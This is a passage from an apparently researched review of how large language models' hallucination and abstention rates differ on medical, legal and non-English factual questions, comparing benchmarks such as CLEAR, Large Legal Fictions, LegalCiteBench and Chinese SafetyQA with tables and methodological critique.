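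*MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) uses 828,974 single statements instead of answers. About 36% come from exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B combined each question with its right option to make a true statement and with a wrong option to make a false one. One true statement, for example, names metformin as the most common treatment for type 2 diabetes. Most of the other statements come with a document, such as a clinical note, to check them against. Like MedHallu, the dataset tests detection, and the team also used it to train a detection model.

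Two of the researchers, both doctoral students in medical fields, checked 400 of the labels. For the 100 statements of general medical knowledge, one accepted 78% of the labels and the other 90%. Even the second student did not accept 10% of them, while Wei and colleagues estimated that roughly 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty.

Testing one fact at a time is a smaller step from recognition towards recall. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) turns entries in a standard medical database into true-or-false questions. Models were often overconfident when wrong and did worse on rare conditions.

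### Adding "I don't know" to an exam

Other researchers have taken existing exam questions and added a way to decline to answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLEAR* with MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. They tested 15 open models on 1,200 questions from each set, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 400.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the right answer and left three wrong ones, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know". They prompted models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out the other answers, and "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough to decide. The last two columns below are calculated from the other two.

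| Average of 17 models (%) | "I don't know" | Wrong answer | "None of the above" | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 8 | 63 | 29 | 89 |
| MedQA | 9 | 52 | 39 | 85 |
| *JAMA* cases | 5 | 71 | 24 | 93 |

"None of the above" counts as the correct answer here. GPT-5.2's responses expressed uncertainty in fewer than 1% of cases on each of the three sets, and GPT-4o's in fewer than 3%.

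The wording of the option for rejecting the answers also mattered. When GPT-5.2 had only one such option for the *JAMA* cases, where all the other answers were wrong, it chose that option over 50% of the time if it read "None of the above", 25% if it read "I don't know" and 20% if it read "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the options mean different things. A model that can rule out all three answers has good reason to choose "None of the above", but "I don't know" would be a strange choice.

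Guo and colleagues also found that larger models improved more at picking the right answer when it was present than at rejecting wrong answers when it was absent. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which rewards models for being helpful. That may be right, but they tested only finished chat models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this training from that of size. Some of the smaller effects are uncertain too. Adding "I don't know" raised GPT-5.2's share of wrong answers by three points on the *JAMA* cases and lowered it by two on MedQA. With 400 questions, either change could be due to chance.

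In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) kept the right answer and instead made some questions unanswerable by having GPT-4.1 mini remove necessary details. They took the questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. Each question had four versions: complete or incomplete, with or without an option to abstain.

They measured uncertainty with *conformal prediction*, which gives each question a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. In its simpler form, it works as follows:

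1. On 30% of the questions, the researchers calculate 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right option.
2. They find the threshold that about 90% of these values do not exceed.
3. For each remaining question, they keep every option whose own 1 − *p* is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 20%. A model that gives four options 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% would have a set of two. The method ensures that the sets contain the right answer about 90% of the time. A larger set means the model is less certain.

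Adding the option to abstain made the sets much larger, while removing key details had a smaller effect. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option makes models both more uncertain and safer. However, the sets may have grown partly because the new option can itself be included in them. The small effect of missing details is more worrying, because a doctor who didn't know a patient's main symptom would be much less sure of the diagnosis. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

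### One model, very different rates

*HealMed* (2026), a test of free-form medical questions in nine languages, counts how often four commercial models explicitly refused to answer and gave no useful information. None did so for any of the 400 English questions. This count leaves out answers that express doubt, and an LLM judge rates the answers from 1 to 5 instead of marking them right or wrong, so there is no hallucination rate to compare with SimpleQA's. Longer answers take more work to grade. For MedExpert, a set of 540 such answers used in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), clinicians highlighted each false passage and explained what was wrong with it.

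GPT-4o took enough of these tests to show how much its abstention rate depends on the task.

| Test | What counts as declining | GPT-4o declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (general knowledge) | Response graded not attempted | 1.0 |
| HealMed, English | Explicit refusal | 0.0 |
| CLEAR | Choosing "I don't know" | under 3 |
| MedHallu | Choosing "not sure" | 66.1 |

Comparing SimpleQA with MedHallu or CLEAR doesn't isolate how the subject affects GPT-4o's caution, because the tests also differ in format and the researchers may have used different versions of the model. The comparison with MedHallu suggests that GPT-4o is far more cautious about medicine than about general knowledge, while the comparison with CLEAR suggests no real difference.

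Not every model makes much use of the "not sure" option in MedHallu. GPT-4o mini chose it only 1.6% of the time, and the medical model OpenBioLLM 0.3%. Qwen2.5-14B chose it 72.1% of the time, and its F1 score rose from 61.9% to 76.2%. The higher score presumably covers only the answers the model judged, so it shows that the model tended to choose "not sure" for answers it would have misjudged, not that it became better at judging them.

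To find out whether rates on general questions carry over to medical ones, a researcher would have to give the same models both kinds of questions, at similar difficulty and with the same prompt, answer format and judge. The researcher would also have to publish all three grades for each subject. Artificial Analysis could provide part of this evidence by publishing the percentages correct and hallucination rates for AA-Omniscience's health questions.

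### Why short medical questions are hard to write

SimpleQA's rules require a single answer that doesn't change, but medical advice does change. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* warns that models can give outdated answers about guidelines, drug approvals and treatments because their training data ends at a certain date. For instance, a question about the age at which cancer screening should begin may need a new answer when the guideline is revised. Naming the guideline and its year would keep the answer constant, but the question would then test memory of a document that doctors may no longer follow.

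The right answer can also depend on the patient. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* points out that details such as how long symptoms have lasted, or what other illnesses the patient has, can change the diagnosis. Including these details makes a question longer. In Med-HALT, questions from the US licensing exam average 118 tokens, ten times as many as those from the two Indian exams. A model that knows every fact involved can still fail such a question by reasoning badly about the case.

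Experts don't always agree either. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the paper that introduced Google's Med-PaLM, notes that exam writers select cases with a generally preferred answer, which many real decisions lack. Ten licensed physicians judged only 86% of a sample of items from *LLMEval-Med* (2025) to be factually correct, a higher share than for the other datasets compared. In MedHal, many of the disputed statements were true only at certain points in a patient's illness or only in a narrow context.

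Removing the options from an exam question doesn't always produce a usable short-answer question. One Med-HALT question asks which of four tumours is the most malignant. The answer is glioblastoma, a brain cancer, but without the other three options there is no fixed list to compare it with. The rules for *R2MED* (2025), a test of medical search, therefore exclude questions that can't be reworded to have one clear answer, along with those that ask for the incorrect option.

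Grading answers to medical questions requires medical knowledge, even when the question is good. The grading guide in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) includes a question about which vitamin is important for blood clotting. Both "Vitamin K" and "phylloquinone", a chemical name for it, are correct, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague. For the universal donor's blood type, the answer must be "O negative", not just "O". An LLM judge that missed equivalences such as "phylloquinone" for "Vitamin K" would count some correct answers as hallucinations.

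Many medical facts meet SimpleQA's rules, including the vitamin, the blood type and the nerve for chewing. But standard textbooks cover these facts, so leading models probably know nearly all of them, and a difficulty filter like SimpleQA's would remove them. The remaining questions would tend to be about rare diseases and obscure drugs. They could still show how a model behaves when it doesn't know a medical fact, but the model's percentage correct would be weak evidence of how often it is right about the conditions doctors see every day.

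## What do tests of legal facts show?

Unlike medicine, law has closed-book tests with short written answers that also record how often a model declines to answer. AI hallucinations also reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving them in October 2026. In 933 of these, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

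### Questions about American court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on questions about these cases. All four models are now obsolete, but some patterns in the results are still instructive.

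The fourteen kinds of question had three levels of difficulty. The easiest asked for facts in a case's heading, such as which court decided it. The next level required some knowledge of the opinion, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision. The hardest asked about legal substance, such as the central holding, which is the legal rule the case established.

Dahl and colleagues could check nine of the fourteen tasks against databases. They define the hallucination rate as the share of *all* questions answered wrongly, which is the incorrect rate. The table gives this rate for GPT-4, which saw three sample questions with answers before each test question.

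| GPT-4's incorrect rate (%) | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18.1 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.0 | 49.1 | 83.1 |
| What is its citation? | 68.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45.2 | 49.8 | – |
| Quote a passage from it | 85.4 | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| Name a case it cites | 82.8 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
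| What year was it overruled? | 72.5 | – | – |
| Does it agree with this other case? | 44.9 | – | – |

Over all these questions, the rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

Some of the lower rates are weak evidence of knowledge. Random guessing about whether a court affirmed or reversed would be wrong half the time, and GPT-4 did barely better. Every case in the first row was real, so a model that always said yes would have a perfect score. When the researchers asked about invented cases, GPT-3.5 accepted between 66% and 97% of them as real, depending on the court.

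Dahl and colleagues think GPT-4 had the opposite bias and tended to deny that any case existed, but their figures suggest that it could often tell real cases from invented ones. Without sample questions, it accepted 80% of the real Supreme Court cases and none of the invented ones. Some of the invented names, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong", may have been easy to recognize as fake.

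The five remaining kinds of question had no reference answers, so the researchers asked each one twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the answers. GPT-4's own two answers about a Supreme Court case's central holding contradicted each other 60% of the time. A contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so at least 30% of the answers must be wrong, although the paper treats 60% as the minimum hallucination rate.

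### Famous and obscure cases

Dahl and colleagues found the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. The questions account for part of this difference. The citation in the prompt reveals a case's level, which is enough to identify the Supreme Court but not which of the 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts decided a case. A random guess among nine justices would also name the author of a Supreme Court opinion about 11% of the time, and GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time. Guessing is much less likely to work for the lower courts, which have many more judges.

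A comparison within the Supreme Court avoids this problem. The researchers ranked its cases by prominence using PageRank, which gives a case more weight if other important cases cite it. On the same questions about the same court, all four models made fewer errors on more prominent cases, and the error rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2.

Accuracy also varied with a case's age, with errors most common on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and least common on those from 1953 to 1969. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the circuits that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's reputation does not reliably predict a model's accuracy on its cases.

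### When GPT-4 declined

Dahl and colleagues write that abstentions were generally rare and did not affect their findings much. That is true of PaLM 2 and Llama 2, but GPT-4 often declined to give a citation, such as "347 U.S. 483" for *Brown v. Board of Education*. The correct rates and hallucination rates below are calculated from the published figures, using the usual definition of hallucination rate.

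| GPT-4 on citations (%) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 13.6 | 68.9 | 17.5 | 80 |
| Courts of appeals | 0.5 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 47 |
| District courts | 0.1 | 27.0 | 72.9 | 27 |

GPT-4's incorrect rate was lowest for the district courts, even though it gave almost no correct citations there. It declined to answer more often as the cases became more obscure, much as GPT-4o did on KoLasSimpleQA's questions about little-known local subjects.

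This caution didn't extend to other questions about the same cases. When asked who wrote a district court opinion, GPT-4 declined 0.1% of the time and was wrong 92.1% of the time. This may be because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with citations in particular, after a New York lawyer made headlines in 2023 for filing fictional citations from ChatGPT.

The prompt can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. When asked for quotations without sample questions, GPT-3.5 declined 77% of requests for Supreme Court cases and practically all of those for the lower courts. With three samples, it never declined and got every quotation wrong. A single abstention rate for law would therefore mean little, even for one model.

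### False premises and confidence

A person researching the law may start from a mistaken belief, so Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises. When asked about the dissent of a Supreme Court justice who had not dissented in the case, GPT-4 described one 69% of the time. It also gave a year of overruling for 53% of cases that no court had overruled. Dahl and colleagues requested "the year only" in the second prompt, which left the model little room to point out the false premise. PaLM 2 accepted almost every false premise.

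Llama 2 accepted almost none, but it often objected that the case or the justice did not exist, although both were real. The researchers counted these objections as successes.

The researchers estimated confidence by asking each question ten more times and counting how often the model repeated its original answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident, and GPT-4 was the most accurate but had a larger gap than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. A statistical correction reduced every gap to about five points or less. However, Llama 2's corrected confidence never rose above 30%, so it would not help a user find answers worth trusting.

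### Legal facts from Wikidata

For *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024), El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues took 8,920 question-answer pairs about legislation and court cases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and supplemented them with Wikipedia. They tested eight open models with up to eight billion parameters, including SaulLM, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on legal text.

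The researchers graded the answers in three ways. Exact matching accepts only the main name in Wikidata, alias matching also accepts listed alternatives such as "U.S.A.", and fuzzy matching accepts any response that contains one of these names. When the prompt included five sample questions and allowed the models to decline, SaulLM got 36% of the questions it attempted right under exact matching, 73% under alias matching and 81% under fuzzy matching. Mistral got 8%, 11% and 63%, with the first two scores low because it tended to answer in full sentences. Fuzzy matching can accept wrong answers, such as "Louisiana, United States" when the correct answer is "United States", so the researchers added rules to catch these cases.

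A separate experiment allowed models to decline to answer. The next table uses fuzzy matching and five sample questions, and its incorrect and hallucination rates are calculated from the published results.

| Model (%) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM, may decline | 48.9 | 11.3 | 39.8 | 81.2 | 22 |
| SaulLM, no such instruction | 62.9 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 100 |
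| Mistral-7B, may decline | 59.4 | 34.8 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B, no such instruction | 59.5 | 39.7 | 0.8 | 60.0 | 98 |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that training on legal documents raised the share of attempted answers that were correct, which they call precision, from 63% to 81%. But when neither model is allowed to decline, SaulLM, the model with the legal training, leads by only about three points. Most of the 18-point gain therefore comes from SaulLM declining more often rather than knowing more law.

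SaulLM was fairly good at choosing when to decline. When allowed to do so, it gave about 26 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. It's unclear whether this ability came from training on legal text, because the team used chat versions of both models, which may also have been trained differently in how to respond.

The sample questions had large and inconsistent effects. When allowed to decline, Llama 2 declined 4.5% of the questions without samples and 83.2% with them, while SaulLM's rate fell from 85.6% to 39.8%. None of the samples had "I don't know" as its answer. Samples improved precision for six of the eight models, partly by showing what kind of answer was expected. For example, when asked who had passed a US law, models without samples named a president instead of a session of Congress.

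The paper also claims that models hallucinate much less than Dahl and colleagues reported, and attributes this to grading that allows for wordy answers. The difference in questions explains the gap better. About half of the Wikidata questions ask for the jurisdiction, language, plaintiff or defendant, which a model can often infer from the name of the case or law. Dahl and colleagues also accepted inexact matches for judges' names and quotations.

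### Citations from newer models

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models closed-book, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Its 23,646 questions are based on 1,000 US court opinions from the past decade. In the main task, a model reads a legal research question based on one opinion and must list the cases the court cited. The score combines the share of the model's citations that the court also cited with the share of the court's citations that the model listed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100.

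That score makes the models look worse than they are, because a real, relevant case counts as an error if the court didn't cite it. A good lawyer working from memory would also score far below 100. Still, exact citations are clearly hard to recall. Demir cites *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which found that the rate of false citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models.

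*LegalCiteBench* also has a "misleading answer rate", which is close to a hallucination rate. Of the responses that score 40 or less, it is the share that name at least one specific case or citation. Three of the models allow a rough comparison with general knowledge:

- GPT-4o mini has a misleading answer rate of 99%, the same as its hallucination rate on SimpleQA.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a rate of 97%. Epoch AI found that it declined 64% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, so its hallucination rate there was at most 36%.
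- Claude Haiku 4.5 has a rate of 98%. It declined 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, so its hallucination rate there was at most 18%.

The two Claude models were far less cautious about case citations than about general knowledge, but the prompt may be the reason rather than the change of subject. *LegalCiteBench* instructs the model to act as a legal research expert and directly list the relevant citations, which discourages it from declining to answer. Under AA-Omniscience's prompt, which is more permissive of declining, Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was only 26%.

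Chen, Yin and Zhou added an instruction not to guess to the prompts for three small open models. Llama 3.1-8B then declined 37% of the time and Qwen3-14B 30%, but Mistral-7B only 2%. The instruction did not make the models' citations more accurate, and hardly any were right with or without it.

Other parts of the test are harder to trust. In one, the model has to identify a case from an anonymous description. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42, although the DeepSeek model had scored almost zero on listing citations. GPT-4o mini, which graded the answers, may have scored some of the wrong ones too highly.

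In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), GPT-4o declined to answer 14.9% of the questions about statutes when it had no documents to consult, compared with 1.0% of the SimpleQA questions. Two smaller models, Qwen 8B and HyperClovaX-14B, rarely declined and got 37% and 30% of the questions wrong. The tests differ in more than subject, so GPT-4o's higher rate of declining doesn't prove that it is more cautious about law.

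### Models that can consult legal sources

Closed-book rates don't apply to the case-law search tools that lawyers often use. Demir cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Search therefore doesn't eliminate hallucination, and a model still has to detect when the retrieved material doesn't contain the answer.

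Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a passage from a US court opinion that cites another case, and the model has to choose what the cited case held. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from a different case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

Six generative models, mostly small and cheap ones, still chose a holding in many of those questions, from 38% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o mini. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose one in only 30%. But it rejected all the holdings in 26% of the questions where one was right, while no generative model did so in more than 8%.

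In a side experiment, Demir removed the passage and showed models only the citation. The strongest picked the right holding about three-quarters of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models evidently recognise much more case law than they can recall, so their very low scores on *LegalCiteBench* don't mean that they have learned almost nothing about these cases.

Training can improve how models judge such answers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) worked on reward models, which score other models' answers and can guide their training. They used 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, with passages that either did or did not contain the answer. When the answer was missing, the reward model had to give a higher score to a response that declined to answer.

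Ministral-8B preferred the better of two responses 59% of the time before training and 85% after the most successful version of the training. That version combined legal and general examples and made good and bad responses similar in length, so that the model couldn't simply favour short ones. General examples alone raised the score to 68%, compared with 62% for the original legal examples alone, so some of what the model must learn about declining to answer is apparently not specific to law.

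The trained model also improved from 54% to 70% on questions about US housing statutes. Its score on US bar exam questions rose from 56% to 61%, which could be chance. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether a model trained with these scores would decline more appropriately when it writes its own answers.

### Is it the field or the rarity of the facts?

The answer to a legal question may hold in only one jurisdiction. "Which Act introduced cyberstalking offences?" has a clear answer in Franzone and colleagues' data because all the documents are about Victoria. A closed-book test would have to name the state in the question.

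Law changes, as medical advice does. An old opinion's author and citation stay the same, but a single new ruling can change whether the opinion is still good law, which matters more to a client. Tests that favour stable answers will therefore tend to measure how well models remember fixed details of cases, such as authors and citations.

Rarity explains much of the error on such records. The models in *Large Legal Fictions* did better on prominent Supreme Court cases than on obscure ones when the field and the questions were the same. The study also sampled cases evenly across years and places, so few people outside the legal profession would read about most of them. The models' high error rates resemble those on KoLasSimpleQA's obscure local subjects, which have nothing to do with law.

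A difference between precedents and laws supports the same conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models wrote long answers, and a law graduate checked the authorities they mentioned. About 67% of the references to precedents were false, compared with 15% of the references to laws. A country has far more court decisions than major laws, and the average decision probably appears in much less text. However, some prompts seem to have included the text of relevant laws, which would also have reduced errors about those laws.

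The type of answer also matters. A citation is mostly numbers, and the models that He and colleagues examined did worse on numbers than on names in Chinese SimpleQA. That would make citations hard to recall even if law were no harder than other subjects.

The field itself could still affect accuracy. *Large Legal Fictions* has no general-knowledge questions for comparison, and AA-Omniscience's law questions are not matched in difficulty with its questions in other fields. A better test would compare legal and general facts that appear equally often in a model's training text and have the same type of answer. Researchers could already run this test on OLMo, because its training text is public.

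## What happens when a specialist question is asked in another language?

If a hospital in Seoul chooses a model by its English general-knowledge score and then asks it medical questions in Korean, both the subject and the language differ from the test. Each change might lower the model's accuracy independently, so that the two losses add up. Or the changes might interact, so that switching to Korean affects accuracy more, or less, for medical questions than for general ones.

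### A test with four sets of questions

To find out, a researcher would need general questions in English, the same questions in Korean, medical questions in English and the same medical questions in Korean. Suppose a model gets 80% of the general questions right in English and 70% in Korean, and 60% of the medical questions right in English. If the losses add up, it will get 50% of the medical questions right in Korean. The departure from this prediction is

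(medical, Korean − medical, English) − (general, Korean − general, English)

A result of zero means that the losses from changing the language and the subject are additive. If the model got 35% of the Korean medical questions right, the result would be −25 − (−10) = −15, so switching to Korean would lower accuracy by 15 points more in medicine than in general knowledge. A positive result would mean that the switch lowers accuracy less in medicine.

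Comparing each question with its own translation partly avoids the problem of unequal difficulty between fields. But if a model answers nearly every general question correctly in both languages, those questions can reveal little about the effect of language. The comparison also depends on whether the researcher counts losses in points or proportions. A fall from 80% to 70% is a loss of ten points, or an eighth of the right answers. Starting from 60%, losing ten points would leave 50%, while losing an eighth would leave 52.5%.

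The same calculation works for hallucination rates if the models write their own answers and the judge records all three grades. Tests in Chinese, Swedish and Persian use parts of this design.

### Chinese questions about law, health and security

*Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents 2,000 short-answer questions in Chinese, each with a multiple-choice version. The team, from Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, included several people who had also worked on Chinese SimpleQA. GPT-4o wrote the questions from material on official Chinese websites and search engines. The team then removed questions that four strong models all answered correctly, and two human experts checked each remaining question.

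The test measures knowledge about safety rather than safe behaviour. Its questions include which ransomware spread through the Windows flaw MS17-010 (WannaCry) and which law first established equal pay for equal work in China (the Labour Law). The team excluded political topics and screened out sensitive questions, so models had little reason to refuse on policy grounds.

A model's score on a knowledge test also may not match how safely it behaves. In a side experiment, Tan and colleagues gave seven models 336 questions with hidden harmful intent and scored the safety of their responses. They expected scores below 75, because a quarter of the questions depended on facts that current models lack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max scored above 75, but GPT-4o did not, although it had beaten Claude on the knowledge test.

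The table gives F-scores for the short-answer questions.

| F-score by category | Questions | o1-preview | Qwen-Max | Doubao-pro-32k | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 2,000 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| Safety theory and technology | 590 | 74.1 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| Crime and regulation | 550 | 69.0 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 40.9 |
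| Prejudice and discrimination | 452 | 73.9 | 68.6 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 40.9 |
| Physical and mental health | 136 | 84.3 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 72.8 | 55.2 | 44.1 |
| Ethics | 130 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 63.9 | 68.5 | 48.5 |
| Rumours and misinformation | 110 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 39.1 |
| Insults and hate | 32 | 69.0 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 37.5 |

Doubao leads GPT-4o by 11 points on crime and regulation but trails it by nearly six on safety theory and technology. GPT-4 scores 21 points higher on safety theory than on crime and regulation, although all the questions are in Chinese. This is probably because facts about computer security are the same everywhere and well documented in English, while Chinese regulations are local knowledge. Specialist questions in Chinese can favour Chinese or American models, depending on the specialty.

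Tan and colleagues conclude that Chinese developers have trained their models specially on Chinese law. That may be true of Alibaba and ByteDance, but on crime and regulation DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 52.0 and Baichuan3-turbo scored 52.9, both about the same as GPT-4o.

Some of the questions are also debatable. One asks which law a personnel manager breaks by selling employees' data, and the reference answer is the Personal Information Protection Law. GLM4-9B's answer was the offence of infringing citizens' personal information in the Criminal Law. Tan and colleagues list this answer as wrong on the test's web page, but the manager may well have broken both laws.

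### Models that stopped declining

The five models that were tested on both SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA were also tested on this set, so their results cover three of the four sets in the design, all except specialist questions in English. The hallucination rates in the table come from the published grades.

| Hallucination rate (%) | General, English | General, Chinese | Specialist, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
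| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| o1-preview | 84 | 66 | 97 |
| o1-mini | 69 | 66 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 49 | 99 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 27.4% of the questions on Chinese SimpleQA but only 0.5% on Chinese SafetyQA. It failed to answer 43.1% of the SafetyQA questions correctly. At its hallucination rate on general Chinese questions, it would have given wrong answers to about 21% of all the SafetyQA questions, but it gave wrong answers to 42.7%. Changing the test doubled the model's hallucination rate, while changing the language had almost no effect on it.

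GPT-4o got about 59% of the questions right on both Chinese tests and also judged the answers on both, so neither difficulty nor a different judge explains the change in how often models decline to answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that models rarely decline because their developers gathered a lot of safety-related training data. More data could explain more right answers, but not why a model that lacks the answer would guess instead of declining.

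The prompt is a more likely reason that Claude stops declining to answer. Tan and colleagues publish their prompts for measuring confidence and testing retrieval, but not the prompt for their main results. In the confidence prompt they ask for the model's best answer, and in a retrieval prompt they instruct it to output only the answer. If the main prompt was similar, it would have discouraged models from declining. The questions may also encourage guessing, since a model can easily produce a plausible number of years for a prison sentence. Testing Claude on the English version of the same questions, with the same prompt, would show whether it also stops declining in English.

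### Multiple choice, confidence and search

Tan and colleagues found that models did much better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. They show this only in a chart, but their confidence figures allow an estimate for two models. GPT-4o's average confidence in its choices was 94.71%, with 97.06% for right answers and 85.62% for wrong ones. Its share of right answers must therefore be

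(94.71 − 85.62) / (97.06 − 85.62) ≈ 79%

The same calculation gives 72% for GPT-4o mini. On the short-answer versions, GPT-4o got 59% right and GPT-4o mini 39%, so having options to choose from added about 20 points for GPT-4o and 33 for GPT-4o mini.

If there were four options, blind guessing would have raised the short-answer scores to only about 70% and 54%. The models must therefore have recognised some answers they couldn't recall, or ruled out some wrong options. Tan and colleagues favour the first explanation, comparing the gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They argue that the models were too confident to have been merely guessing. But GPT-4o was also 86% confident on average when it chose a wrong option, so its confidence is weak evidence that it knew the answer.

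The models' stated confidence on the short-answer questions was no more reliable. Whenever they stated a confidence above 50%, their accuracy fell short of it. The o1 models at least gave low confidence to some answers, and Qwen2.5-3B gave it to most of its answers.

The test has no useful abstention rates, but one retrieval experiment comes close to measuring whether models can detect when they don't know an answer. Models could request a web search if they were unsure. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o requested one 3.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 14.2%. GPT-4o got about 21% of these questions wrong without searching, so it can have requested a search for at most about one in six of the questions it got wrong.

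When the researchers supplied search results with every question, the estimated share of right answers rose to 90% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4o mini. The gains on the short-answer questions were smaller than on Chinese SimpleQA, though small models again gained the most. Asking models to review their own answers improved results by less than five points and made the o1 models' results worse.

### The same medical questions in English and Swedish

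Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) test models on specialist questions in two languages in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*. They took multiple-choice questions from ten English medical datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and used GPT-5.4 to translate them into Swedish. Three other models then checked the translations for mistakes, such as a "non-tender" abdomen in English becoming "tender" in Swedish. The main results cover the 9,733 questions without unresolved problems.

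| Correct (%) | English, with reasoning | Swedish, with reasoning | English, without | Swedish, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 81.0 | – | – |
| Gemma 4-31B | 78.7 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7 | 76.3 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.8 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.8 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 57.4 | 53.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | 44.9 | 32.5 |

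All ten models in the main comparison did worse in Swedish. With reasoning, none lost more than 2.7 points. Without it, losses ranged from 3.0 to 12.4 points and were largest for the smallest models. For the six models that can run with or without reasoning, it cut the average loss from 6.2 points to 1.7.

Five of these six models began their reasoning in English on nearly every Swedish question, usually by restating the question, in effect translating it before answering. Because the medical facts are the same in both languages, the larger losses without reasoning suggest that the models had learned many of these facts but had trouble recalling them when asked in Swedish.

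Local facts showed nearly the opposite pattern. On MultiLoKo, the best models lost three to six points when questions about local subjects were in English. Kunz found that Gemma 3-27B was equally accurate in Swedish and English on facts about Sweden, while its successor here lost about three points in Swedish on medicine when it answered directly. The models and scoring differ, so this comparison doesn't measure how language and subject interact. But it fits the idea that English helps most with subjects that English text covers best. If so, the language penalty for medicine is a poor guide to the penalty for Swedish law.

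Models with similar accuracy in both languages didn't always get the same questions right in both, as with Gemma on the questions about Sweden. The four largest open models, with reasoning, each answered between 793 and 1,150 of the 9,733 questions (8% to 12%) correctly in only one language. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning did so for 2,100 questions. Its accuracy in each language implies that it got about 1,460 of these right only in English and 640 only in Swedish. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, especially for small models that often guess.

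Translation errors could exaggerate the gap, but probably not by much. The larger open models lost an average of 3.4 points both on questions where the checks found no error and on questions with unresolved errors. However, language models did all the checking, and a review by Swedish-speaking clinicians is still under way. GPT-5.4 also took a test that it had translated itself, before the corrections.

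Molavi and colleagues cite two earlier studies, MedExpQA and MMedBench, which also found that accuracy on medical questions depends on the language.

### What this says about declining

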